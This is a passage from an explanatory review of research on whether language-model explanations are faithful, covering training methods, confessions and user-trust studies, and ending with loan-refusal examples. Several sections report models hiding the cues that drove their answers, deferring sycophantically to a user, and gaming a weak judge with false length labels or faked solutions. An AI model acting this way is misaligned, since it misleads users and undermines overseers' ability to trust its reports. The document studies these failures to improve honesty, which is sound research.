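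| Style, for a 13-billion-parameter model classifying tweets | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The one-word limit partly explains the low scores for the first two styles. Even the word the researchers measured as most influential flipped the answer in only 30.4% of the training examples they checked, because most tweets contain more than one clue. Training on correct classifications instead of explanations barely improved faithfulness and sometimes reduced it.

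Training in one style often helped with the others. Models that had learned only to name the important word became better at blanking it out and at changing it to produce a sentence that goes against the original answer. Transfer to new classification tasks was weaker and consistent only for naming words. A model trained on tweets gained 7.2 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 4.4 points on classifying news.

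Doi and colleagues found that the model trained on tweets was not simply repeating words from its training. It often named "not" and "hate" when classifying tweets, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" when classifying news. But anyone could guess that "Google" matters to a headline's topic. To show that the model had learned about itself, the researchers would need to compare it with one trained on the words that influence a different model.

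### Reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer

Some researchers reward a model when its reasoning lets a reader predict how it will answer a related question. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave a second model a question with a planted cue, along with the first model's reasoning trace and answer. The second model had to predict what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace, up to ten times, until the second model predicted correctly. The researchers then trained the first model towards the successful rewrites and away from the misleading originals.

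With GPT-OSS-120B, the reader went from detecting 12% of cue-driven answers to detecting 87% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reader wrongly blamed the cue in less than 3% of the other cases.

In one question, a woman who had eaten a donut that her husband was saving asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and added that she thought it wasn't. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her both before and after the training, though it would have called the act unacceptable if she had not given her opinion. Its original trace repeated her opinion but justified the answer on the grounds that taking a donut is minor. After training, the sycophancy remained but was visible in the trace, which first contained an argument that eating the donut was wrong and then a statement that the model would adjust its response to fit her view.

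This may be easier to achieve in a trace than in an explanation that follows the answer. If the model writes in its trace that it will defer to the user, writing this can cause it to defer, which makes the statement true.

The training helped much less on ordinary related questions, such as the same question about a different substance or with "most" changed to "least". The reader's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better traces. Training on one kind of question also did not improve results on the other.

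The improvement also depended on the type of cue. Hase and Potts used a combined score that is high only if the reader correctly identifies both the answers that were influenced by a cue and those that were not. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect.

### Confessions

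OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to keep the reward for honesty separate from the reward for a good answer. The model answers the user, then writes a report, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and admitting a fault never lowers the score for the answer.

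OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

Like a reward model, the judge can't inspect the model's internals. OpenAI is betting that honesty is the easiest way to get a good score. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with a hard programming task. If the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a fake solution, cheating earns more reward on average. But if the model can also show the judge how it cheated, and the judge will accept this more than half the time, confessing earns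 more than lying again.

An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

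That works because a judge can check a sentence's length once someone points out the problem. The argument is weaker when the judge could not confirm the fault even after a confession, because a model might then score higher by admitting something trivial. If the lender's model confessed to a slightly unclear sentence but did not mention Ana's postcode, a judge with no way to test the postcode's influence might give it a full score.

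Confessions are also about whether the model followed instructions, which only partly explains why it gave an answer. Barak and colleagues found that monitors could often detect the influence of hints and biases better by reading the reasoning trace than by reading the confession. They acknowledge that a model might answer developers' questions honestly but not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

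### Have the models learned about themselves?

A model could earn most of these rewards by learning when people usually expect a certain kind of factor to matter. The poor transfer between types of factor suggests that models do this, at least partly. Cheah and colleagues found that Llama's training on random words carried over slightly to opinions, with a correlation of 0.178, but training on opinions did not carry over to random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

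*Would this change your answer?* trained models to give open-ended explanations of other behaviour, then tested them on hints. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to mention hints whether or not they had affected its answer. In one test it attributed its answer to the hint in 84% of cases where the hint had mattered and 82% of cases where it had not. A model with 397 billion parameters was better at telling these cases apart, at 61% and 31%. But Claude Opus, given the same transcript and asked why "the model" had answered as it did, explained the answers about as well, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard even the larger model's success is not evidence of self-knowledge.

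Li and colleagues obtained a more favourable result by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of how hints had affected Qwen's answers. After training, Qwen correctly predicted both whether its answer would change without the hint and what that answer would be 83.4% of the time. Llama made the same predictions about Qwen correctly 58.1% of the time. Before training, Qwen had predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had designed the hint prompt so that about half the answers changed.

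*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers another reason to think that models learn more than a set of phrases. Models trained on fixed explanations of how the original model responded to hints gave explanations that matched their own new behaviour better than the original model's. This held for the model in the main experiment and four others. A model that had only memorised the training labels would have kept describing the original model's behaviour.

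Coin flips are a simpler test, because the right description is a number that the model can't get from general knowledge. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to simulate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of heads. They taught it to state the chance for half of the coins. For another 40, they rewarded it only when the number it stated fitted its own flips. On the last ten coins, which were not used in this second stage, the $R^2$ between the chances it stated and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A second model that had learned the true chances for all the other 90 coins did about as well, at 0.62.

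The same method worked for general rules about which requests a model would refuse. When another model used the rules to write requests that should lead to a refusal, the trained model refused 92% of them, up from 36% before training. But early versions of the training rewarded vagueness. Models often said they followed the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so doesn't help predict refusals. The researchers had to ask for specific rules and design the scoring to favour them.

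These results make it likely that training can improve self-report, at least for the kinds of influence covered in training. Extending this to newer models may be difficult because the usual cues are losing their effect. Mayne and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such cues reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue never changes a model's answer, there are no examples from which the model can learn to report its influence. But blunter hints still swayed some recent models in the medical tests described earlier.

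### The reward and the form of the conversation

In the clearest of these experiments, which used BiasQA, Ferreira and colleagues changed the reward but kept the questions, the starting model and the form of the explanations the same. With the larger reward model, concealed reliance on the profession rose under ordinary reward and fell when the reward model also had information about which answers had depended on the profession. The conversational form of the explanations can't account for that difference.

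The explanations from Cheah and colleagues' models became more faithful, but they were still short and in ordinary language, and they still left most things out. The reward changed whether they included the factor that made the difference. This fits the reading of Miller's account in which people can select causes for a listener and still tell the truth.

However, rewards for approval are unlikely to be the only cause of unfaithful explanations. Before training, Cheah and colleagues' models could barely tell which insertions had changed their answers, even when asked directly, so they had to learn to recognise these influences as well as report them honestly. Ferreira and colleagues' starting model had already been through preference training at Meta, so its concealment in Math Book doesn't show what a model would do without such training. To separate the effect of approval rewards from other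 causes, researchers would need to take models with the same initial training on text and reward only some of them for approval.

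## Studies of users: what satisfies them and what misleads them

Training a model on people's approval is likely to make its explanations more faithful only if people tend to approve of faithful ones. Experiments on users provide evidence about this, but they measure several things that are easy to confuse. The lender's explanation might satisfy Ana because it seemed clear and answered her question. It might also increase her trust in the lender's model, help her understand the model well enough to predict what it would do with her next application, or help her decide when to rely on it, so that she accepts its good decisions and challenges its bad ones. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, Ana might trust the model completely and accept every answer, yet be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

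### Explanations with no content

In an older psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people using a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher needed to go first.

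Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect with a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the app was.

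| People out of ten who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it had processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad it recommended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These groups were very small, and everyone in them had a background in IT. The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the fuller explanations described a process that did not exist. Most people who read either kind of explanation felt that they understood the process.

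Poor explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with help from an AI. People were less likely to follow the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. They tended to go with their own intuitions, and most people probably trust their opinion of a song more than their knowledge of nutrition. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) also found that adding explanations did not raise people's reported trust.

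Explanations can also make people trust a system too little. In an image-recognition experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense in human terms, regardless of how accurate the system had been while they used it. If an accurate system uses a method that is alien to people, a faithful explanation of that method could therefore make them trust the system less than they should.

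### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, based on what the model had written. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and most of the questions were too hard for the participants to answer themselves.

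In one experiment the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically ran to 115 words and its short ones to 34, while the briefest version gave no reasons and only stated how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer the longer its explanation was, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with a statistic called the AUC, which compares a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one:

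$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in the right answer} > \text{confidence in the wrong answer})$$

Guessing would give a score of 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Both scores are low partly because the researchers had told the models to sound sure or unsure regardless of how sure they were. With ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. But the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out information the models had about their own reliability.

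Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy much better. This is one of the few user studies that compare what an explanation conveys with something measured inside the model.

Better-placed confidence did not lead to better decisions, however. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases, so doubting the model's answer was not much help to participants who had no better one.

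*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports no sign that explanation style substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

### Judging answers that people cannot check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who had to rely on explanations because they could not easily check the answers. The problems were physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

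The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

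| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust | Helped them understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

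Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but by their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers in general. They accepted right answers 14 percentage points more often and wrong answers 4 points more often. A better-supported criticism of the one-sided argument is that people who read it still accepted 58% of the wrong answers, the highest figure in the table.

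People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments for and against the answer. But each condition included only about 100 wrong answers, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. The 7-point gap between this condition and showing the answer alone could easily be due to chance.

The last column is the most relevant to self-explanations. People said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, the highest share for any type of explanation, compared with 56.5% of R1's traces. However, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote these arguments after seeing only the problem and R1's answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. Some may have described R1's method by luck. In the example that Palod and colleagues publish, an integral, V3's argument uses much the same steps as R1's trace. But half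 of R1's answers were wrong, and an argument that a wrong answer is correct is unlikely to reveal the mistake that produced it.

This shows that an explanation can make people feel they understand a model even when whoever wrote it had no access to the model's workings. It doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful explanations, because the traces were long and rambling, and reasoning traces can be unfaithful too.

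People did not always judge answers more accurately when they found an explanation helpful. When they said a trace had helped them, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they said it had not. With arguments on both sides, they judged 64% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 51% when they did not.

False trust varied widely with how much participants knew. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew how to solve the problem, might manage it with more time, or could not solve it. When they saw a one-sided argument, false trust was 33% among those who knew how, 37% among those who might manage and 54% among those who could not. With no explanation, the figures were 29%, 51% and 54%, so much of the false trust came from not knowing the subject.

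Palod and colleagues are most concerned about people in the middle group, who seemed especially likely to accept wrong answers after reading a short summary of the trace. Their false trust was 45% with a summary and 36% with arguments on both sides. People who could not solve the problem at all did slightly better with the full trace than with arguments on both sides. These comparisons are even less certain than the main ones, because they split about 200 judgements per condition among three groups.

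The two-sided arguments may help because weak objections suggest that the answer is right. R1's answer to the integral was correct, and V3's case against it consisted mostly of slips that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who noticed that none of these slips had occurred could reasonably become more confident in the answer, even without knowing how R1 reached it. This fits the suggestion by Herrewijnen and colleagues that people should treat explanations as arguments to assess.

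### When a few causes are not enough

The music-recommender study that Miller describes suggests that detailed explanations don't always do badly with people, as they should if people always preferred a few selected causes. In that study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people printed explanations of the songs a program had picked for them and asked why they thought it had picked each one.

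People given explanations that were both sound (truthful) and complete understood the program best and trusted the explanations most. People trusted complete but unsound explanations least, though they found them well worth the effort. They felt that sound but incomplete explanations took the most effort for what they gained. People therefore liked incomplete explanations least only if "liking" an explanation means finding it worth reading rather than trusting it.

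Each version had only four or five readers. The score for understanding was the number of correct statements a person made minus the incorrect ones, which favours people whose explanations gave them more to say. Participants' trust was also a rough guide to quality. They rated soundness and completeness almost the same, even when the researchers had made one high and the other low.

The result is less of a problem for Miller's account than it seems. Explaining a whole system differs from explaining one decision, and the incomplete explanations were also not selective in Miller's sense. The researchers had removed information without considering what the listener knew or which foil the listener had in mind. The explanations were still complicated, since they showed several of the 100 decision trees that had voted on each song, with up to seven musical features in each tree.

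The unsound explanations came closer to giving a single cause, because they reduced the choice of song to one feature. One participant complained that the explanation kept going back to loudness. Miller's account predicts this complaint, because a single cause satisfies people only if it answers the question they have. Loudness might explain why the program picked these songs rather than the ones it rejected, but if the program gives loudness as the reason for two recommended songs, that can't explain why it picked one rather than the other.

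### Explanations aimed at the asker's mistake

An explanation that cites the right cause for the listener can also teach them something. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates.

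An ordinary explanation, which the researchers call unilateral, lists everything in favour of pilates: it isn't too intense, it builds muscle and flexibility, and Natalie can do it indoors with a group. The contrastive explanation starts from the mistake people are likely to make. It says that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility, and it leaves out advantages that don't distinguish the two.

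The researchers trained a simple scoring rule on ordinary people's choices to find the likely mistake. They used a similar rule, trained on an expert's choices, to identify the points on which the two exercises differed, and GPT-4 turned these into prose. Participants did 14 tasks with the AI's help, then five without it. The table shows their accuracy on those last five, adjusted for how well they had done before the AI helped them, and how often they followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

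| Explanation | Right without help afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People who read explanations contrasting the answer with the likely mistake learned significantly more than those who read unilateral explanations, though the gain was less than half a question out of five. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI's help. People more open to others' views benefited more. The study measured learning only immediately afterwards.

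The evidence that fitting the contrast to people matters is weaker than the evidence for the headline result. Contrasts with the likely mistake did six points better than contrasts with a random alternative, a difference that was only marginally significant. Contrasts with the person's own first choice had no significant advantage over unilateral explanations, although they should have fitted best because the AI knew the foil. People also felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised a choice they had already made. The likely mistake was predicted for people in general, so the study doesn't show what explanations tailored to each individual could achieve.

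People's feelings poorly predicted how much they learned. Among those who had an AI's help, feeling competent did not correlate with learning, and enjoyment had a very slight negative correlation with it. People who felt more connected to the AI, on a measure that included trust, tended to be more accurate but also to follow more wrong advice.

Contrastive explanations did not protect people from that wrong advice. A possible reason is that when the AI was wrong, the alternative it argued against was also wrong, and usually worse. Buçinca and colleagues cite better results from a fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). In that study, explanations that gave evidence both for and against a claim made people less likely to accept a model's wrong verdict, but people remained overconfident in their wrong judgements.

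The exercise study also shows that teaching someone about a subject is different from telling them how a model works. When the AI gave wrong advice, the researchers had taken its recommendation from the rule trained on ordinary people but its reasons from the expert's rule. The explanation therefore did not describe what had produced the recommendation, though its facts about pilates could still be true and participants could still learn from them.

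### Comparing ratings with faithfulness

Most of these experiments tested whether people could tell that an answer was wrong, not whether its explanation was faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a correct answer and a faithful explanation don't always go together. If a model drops a minus sign and its explanation includes that step, the explanation is faithful, but it may still persuade someone to accept the wrong answer. Studies of wrong answers therefore show that satisfaction is weak evidence, but not that satisfying explanations are usually false.

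*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing faithfulness. The researchers showed 99 people headlines that a model had suggested for news articles, with various kinds of explanation, including some that the model had been told to make false. People trusted the false explanations as much as the others when they rated each response separately, but placed them lower when they ranked responses side by side. People normally see only one explanation, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use. But the researchers assumed, without checking, that the other explanations were faithful. The false explanations may also have ranked lower because they made less sense, rather than because people detected that the model was misdescribing itself.

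*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) reports that laypeople tended to trust explanations more when they were more faithful, though the effect was not always significant. Domain experts consistently based their trust on whether the explanation matched their own expectations. Expertise may help people notice a bad medical argument, for example, but it can also lead them to reject a faithful explanation of a model that reasons differently from them.

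Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measuring both how plausible people found a model's explanations and how well the same explanations predicted the model's other answers. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is sensible, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

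The researchers generated related questions like this one and had people work out which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They defined an explanation's precision as the share of these implied answers that matched the model's own answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, which people judged by whether an explanation was factually correct and coherent.

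Precision does detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But the people working out the implied answers often disagreed, and such noise can hide a weak correlation. The models tested are also old, and precision has the same limits as other tests based on prediction.

Chen and colleagues infer that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more precise. That follows if people approve of precise and imprecise explanations equally, because the reward then favors neither. Training for approval would make explanations less faithful only if people preferred the unfaithful ones. In the algebra experiment, the reward model did favor unfaithful explanations, giving higher scores to correct answers that hid their use of the forbidden solution.

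## Whether tailored and directive explanations can stay faithful

People who ask a lender why it refused them often also want to know what to do next. Advice should be easier to check than most explanations, because someone can make the suggested change and see whether the decision changes. But advice can lead to an approval without revealing what caused the refusal, and people may like advice even when following it wouldn't change the decision.

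### What a directive explanation contains

Tim Miller was one of the researchers who proposed directive explanations, which tell people what to do to get a different decision. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, point out that "your income needs to be higher than $42,000" gives a destination but no route. They define a directive explanation as six things:

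$$(x,\ c,\ \pi,\ f,\ y,\ y')$$

Here $x$ is the original case, $c$ is the counterfactual case and $f$ is the model. The model's actual decision is $y = f(x)$, and the decision the person wants is $y' = f(c)$. The route is $\pi$, a policy that gives an action for each situation the person might reach on the way from $x$ to $c$.

A policy is more flexible than a list of steps, which matters because actions can fail. Singh and colleagues use a standard framework, the Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost and leads to different outcomes with different probabilities. In this framework, the chance that a single action $a$ leads to the desired decision is

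$$P(y' \mid x, a) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\ \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y']$$

where $x'$ is a situation that the action might lead to. The first factor is the chance of ending up in that situation, which depends on the world. The second is 1 if the model would then give the desired decision and 0 if it would not. To be faithful, an explanation has to be right about the model. To be good advice, it has to be right about the world too.

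### Which explanations people preferred

Singh and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on loan records and picked 15 applicants, nine it refused and six it approved. They asked 54 people to act as loan officers and rank three explanations for each applicant, which gave 810 rankings. Every explanation included the value at which the decision would change. One gave only that value, another added general advice such as reducing total debt, and the third added a specific action such as paying off a car loan. People put the specific action first in 49% of the rankings, the general advice in 26% and the version without advice in 25%.

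Two of the three versions contained advice, so participants choosing at random would have put a version with advice first 67% of the time. The counts for each scenario show that participants did so 80% of the time for refused applicants, but only 69% for approved ones. The lower figure is not surprising, since the advice to approved applicants was often about how to lose the loan. Amir, for example, learned that the lender would have refused him if his credit card limit had been above $5,000, and that he could reach this amount by increasing his limit. Only 11 of the 54 participants put that version first.

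The study measured preference, not faithfulness. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, using actions from financial advice websites and examples from a prototype program. Participants chose what to tell somebody else and had no way to check the advice.

One of the two most popular pieces of advice shows why this matters. Julie earns $55,000 and has a debt-to-income ratio of 52%. The advice was that paying off her car loan would bring the ratio below 33%, and 38 participants put this version first. Her profile mentioned the car loan but not its size. If the ratio compares her yearly debt payments with her salary, the car loan would have to cost her more than

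$$(0.52 - 0.33) \times \$55{,}000 = \$10{,}450$$

a year, or about $870 a month. That is possible, but nothing in her profile suggested it.

A follow-up study, *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024), used computer-generated explanations. When people compared explanations in pairs, they found directive ones more actionable than those that gave only the counterfactual case. But when a second group rated each explanation separately, the two kinds did about equally well at helping people identify a feasible action. One participant remarked that an average person would already know some ways to improve a credit score.

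In the loan scenarios, the second group also rated directive explanations higher for helping them understand the reasons for the decision. This is odd, because listing steps the applicant could take adds no information about the reasons for the model's decision. The published statistics for that question are also inconsistent with each other. If the effect is real, people again felt they understood a decision better without learning more about it. Neither study tested whether anyone could follow the advice and get a different decision.

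### The $42,000 threshold

In one scenario from the first study, the lender refuses Evan a $12,500 loan because of his $30,000 income. The researchers found the $42,000 threshold by changing only his income. The specific advice was that he could reach it through a promotion, a second job or a new job.

This explanation makes two claims that need different evidence. Anyone who can run the model can check the claim that it would approve Evan at $42,000 by entering that income. The claim that these actions could raise his income by 40% is about Evan and the employers near him, so running the model again cannot check it.

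Some participants saw the problem. Several people found the advice condescending, and one wrote, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done." The version without advice got 19 first choices in this scenario, almost as many as the 20 for the version with specific advice.

Even if both claims are true, the advice can fail, because an action may change something else that the model uses. Suppose that the lender's score is Evan's income in thousands of dollars plus two points for each year in his current job, and that he needs 52 points. (These numbers are made up, but they give the same threshold.)

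| What Evan does | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | 5 | 40 | Refused |
| Gets a promotion | $42,000 | 5 | 52 | Approved |
| Takes a new job | $42,000 | 0 | 42 | Refused |
| Takes a better-paid new job | $52,000 | 0 | 52 | Approved |

The $42,000 threshold is correct only if Evan stays in his job, so one of the three suggested actions would leave him $10,000 short.

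The real scenarios contain a similar risk. The lender refused Loren because the total limit on her credit cards was too high, and the specific advice was to combine some of the cards into a new loan. But it refused another applicant, Kajol, because her credit report contained too many enquiries, and advised her not to apply for new loans for six months. The extra enquiry from a new loan might not hurt Loren's application, but the researchers could not learn that by changing only her card limit.

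A language model that refused Evan and then advised him from general knowledge would not have checked either claim. It could write a convincing letter just from knowing that lenders prefer higher incomes and that people can earn more by changing jobs. In the tests of self-generated counterfactuals, models often suggested changes too small to flip their own decisions.

The lender could check the claim about the model by rerunning the application with the suggested income before sending the letter, several times if the answers vary. For the claim about the world, it would have to ask Evan about his circumstances or tell him that the suggestion is a guess. Singh and colleagues also recommend dialogue, since the explainer may not know how much of a burden an action would be for the person.

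### Conditions for faithful tailoring

Choosing causes to suit the asker need not make an explanation false, as Ana and her adviser showed. A tailored explanation can stay faithful if it meets four conditions:

1. Every cause it cites influenced the decision.
2. It does not contradict what other people hear about the same decision.
3. It leaves out nothing that the asker needs to avoid a false conclusion about the contrast they asked about.
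4. Any change it recommends would produce the decision it promises.

An explanation that recommends a change has to cite the real causes of the decision as well as give advice that works, or it will mislead people who want to challenge the decision or understand how the model treats others. The advice to "earn more" can work whatever led to a refusal, because a higher income might outweigh almost anything else in an application.

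Almost any detail in a prompt may influence a language model slightly, so researchers would have to decide in advance how large an effect counts, such as a change of ten percentage points in how often the model approves the application. If an explanation calls one detail the main reason, they would also have to compare that detail's effect with the effects of the others.

Banning contradictions is useful, even though true statements cannot contradict one another, because people can check for contradictions without any access to the model. If an applicant's letter says that a missed payment played no part and an auditor's report says that it was decisive, at least one of them is wrong. Both can be right if they merely cite different causes.

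An explanation can meet the condition on omissions and still be selective. A practical test of an omission is whether learning the missing cause would change what the asker does about the decision.

### One refusal explained to three people

Suppose the pass mark is 52 points in Evan's postcode and 40 everywhere else, and the lender introduced the higher mark in its latest update. An applicant, an auditor and an engineer might ask different questions about the same refusal.

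| | Evan | Auditor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me, and what can I do? | Why did you refuse Evan but approve people like him elsewhere? | Why did this version refuse him when the last one approved him? |
| Faithful answer | Your area has a higher pass mark. You would reach it with $42,000 in your current job. | The pass mark is 52 in his postcode and 40 elsewhere. | The update raised the pass mark in his postcode from 40 to 52. |
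| Check | Rerun with the higher income, then with another postcode | Rerun many applications with only the postcode changed | Run both versions on his application |

The lender might prefer to tell Evan only that his income was too low. This would cite a real cause and give advice that works, since a higher income would have got him the loan. It also would not contradict what the auditor and the engineer heard. But Evan might take a second job instead of complaining or going to a lender that ignores postcodes. He would believe that his finances were too weak for this lender, even though it would have approved him with the same finances at another address.

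So the income-only letter fails because it leaves out the postcode, although everything in it is true. The rules of selection do not prevent this omission, because either income or postcode can explain why Evan was refused rather than approved, and the lender can choose whichever suits it. If Evan had asked only what income he would need, "$42,000 in your current job" would have been a fair answer.

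The auditor needs to know more than the cause of one refusal. An auditor may take the lender's silence about a factor as a denial that it mattered, so the lender should also list the factors it tested and found to make no difference, although Evan would learn little from that list.

If a language model made the decision, there would be no pass mark to look up. The lender could still run Evan's application 100 times with each of two postcodes. If approvals rose from 10 with the first postcode to 85 with the second, Evan and the auditor would have good evidence that the postcode mattered.

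The engineer may want to know how the model uses the postcode. The model might treat the area as a sign that people there fail to repay, or as a sign of their ethnic background. Both could produce the same approval rates, so the engineer would have to look inside the model to tell them apart, as with Haiku's addition. Explanations for experts may therefore be the hardest to keep faithful, because experts often ask about the model's steps as well as its inputs.

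### Translating an explanation and assessing an argument

One way to base a tailored explanation on real causes is to find the causes first and tailor the wording afterwards. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could translate the output of other explanation methods, which is often accurate but hard for laypeople to read. The model would adjust the terminology and detail for each reader. This resembles Hilton's two stages of explanation.

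The translation can introduce its own errors. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may read too much into the results, leave some out or invent causal claims. They recommend restricting the prompt, giving the output a fixed structure and adding a step to verify it. For the lender, this could mean giving the model a list of tested causes and rejecting any letter that cites something else. That check would catch an invented cause but miss the omission in the letter that mentioned only Evan's income, so the lender would need a second check for missing causes. Neither check would help if the list itself were wrong.

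Herrewijnen and colleagues hold two views that seem to conflict. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so an explanation's usefulness depends on its faithfulness. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments, whose value does not come from revealing how the model reached its conclusion.

The conflict mostly disappears once we consider what the person will do with the explanation. A doctor can check the model's argument for a verdict about a patient's heart and, if the argument is sound, act on it even if the model reached the verdict another way. Evan can't do this with his loan refusal, because whether earning more would help him depends on how the lender's model responds. He needs a faithful explanation of the refusal, not just a sound argument that people on low incomes should borrow less.

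Someone deciding how far to rely on a model also needs its explanations to be faithful. If the doctor takes a good argument from the model as evidence that it reasons well about hearts, they may trust its next verdict too much.

### Evidence in place of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more radical change to decision-support tools, called evaluative AI. Miller compares two hypothetical friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most explainable AI resembles Bluster, whereas evaluative AI would work more like Prudence.

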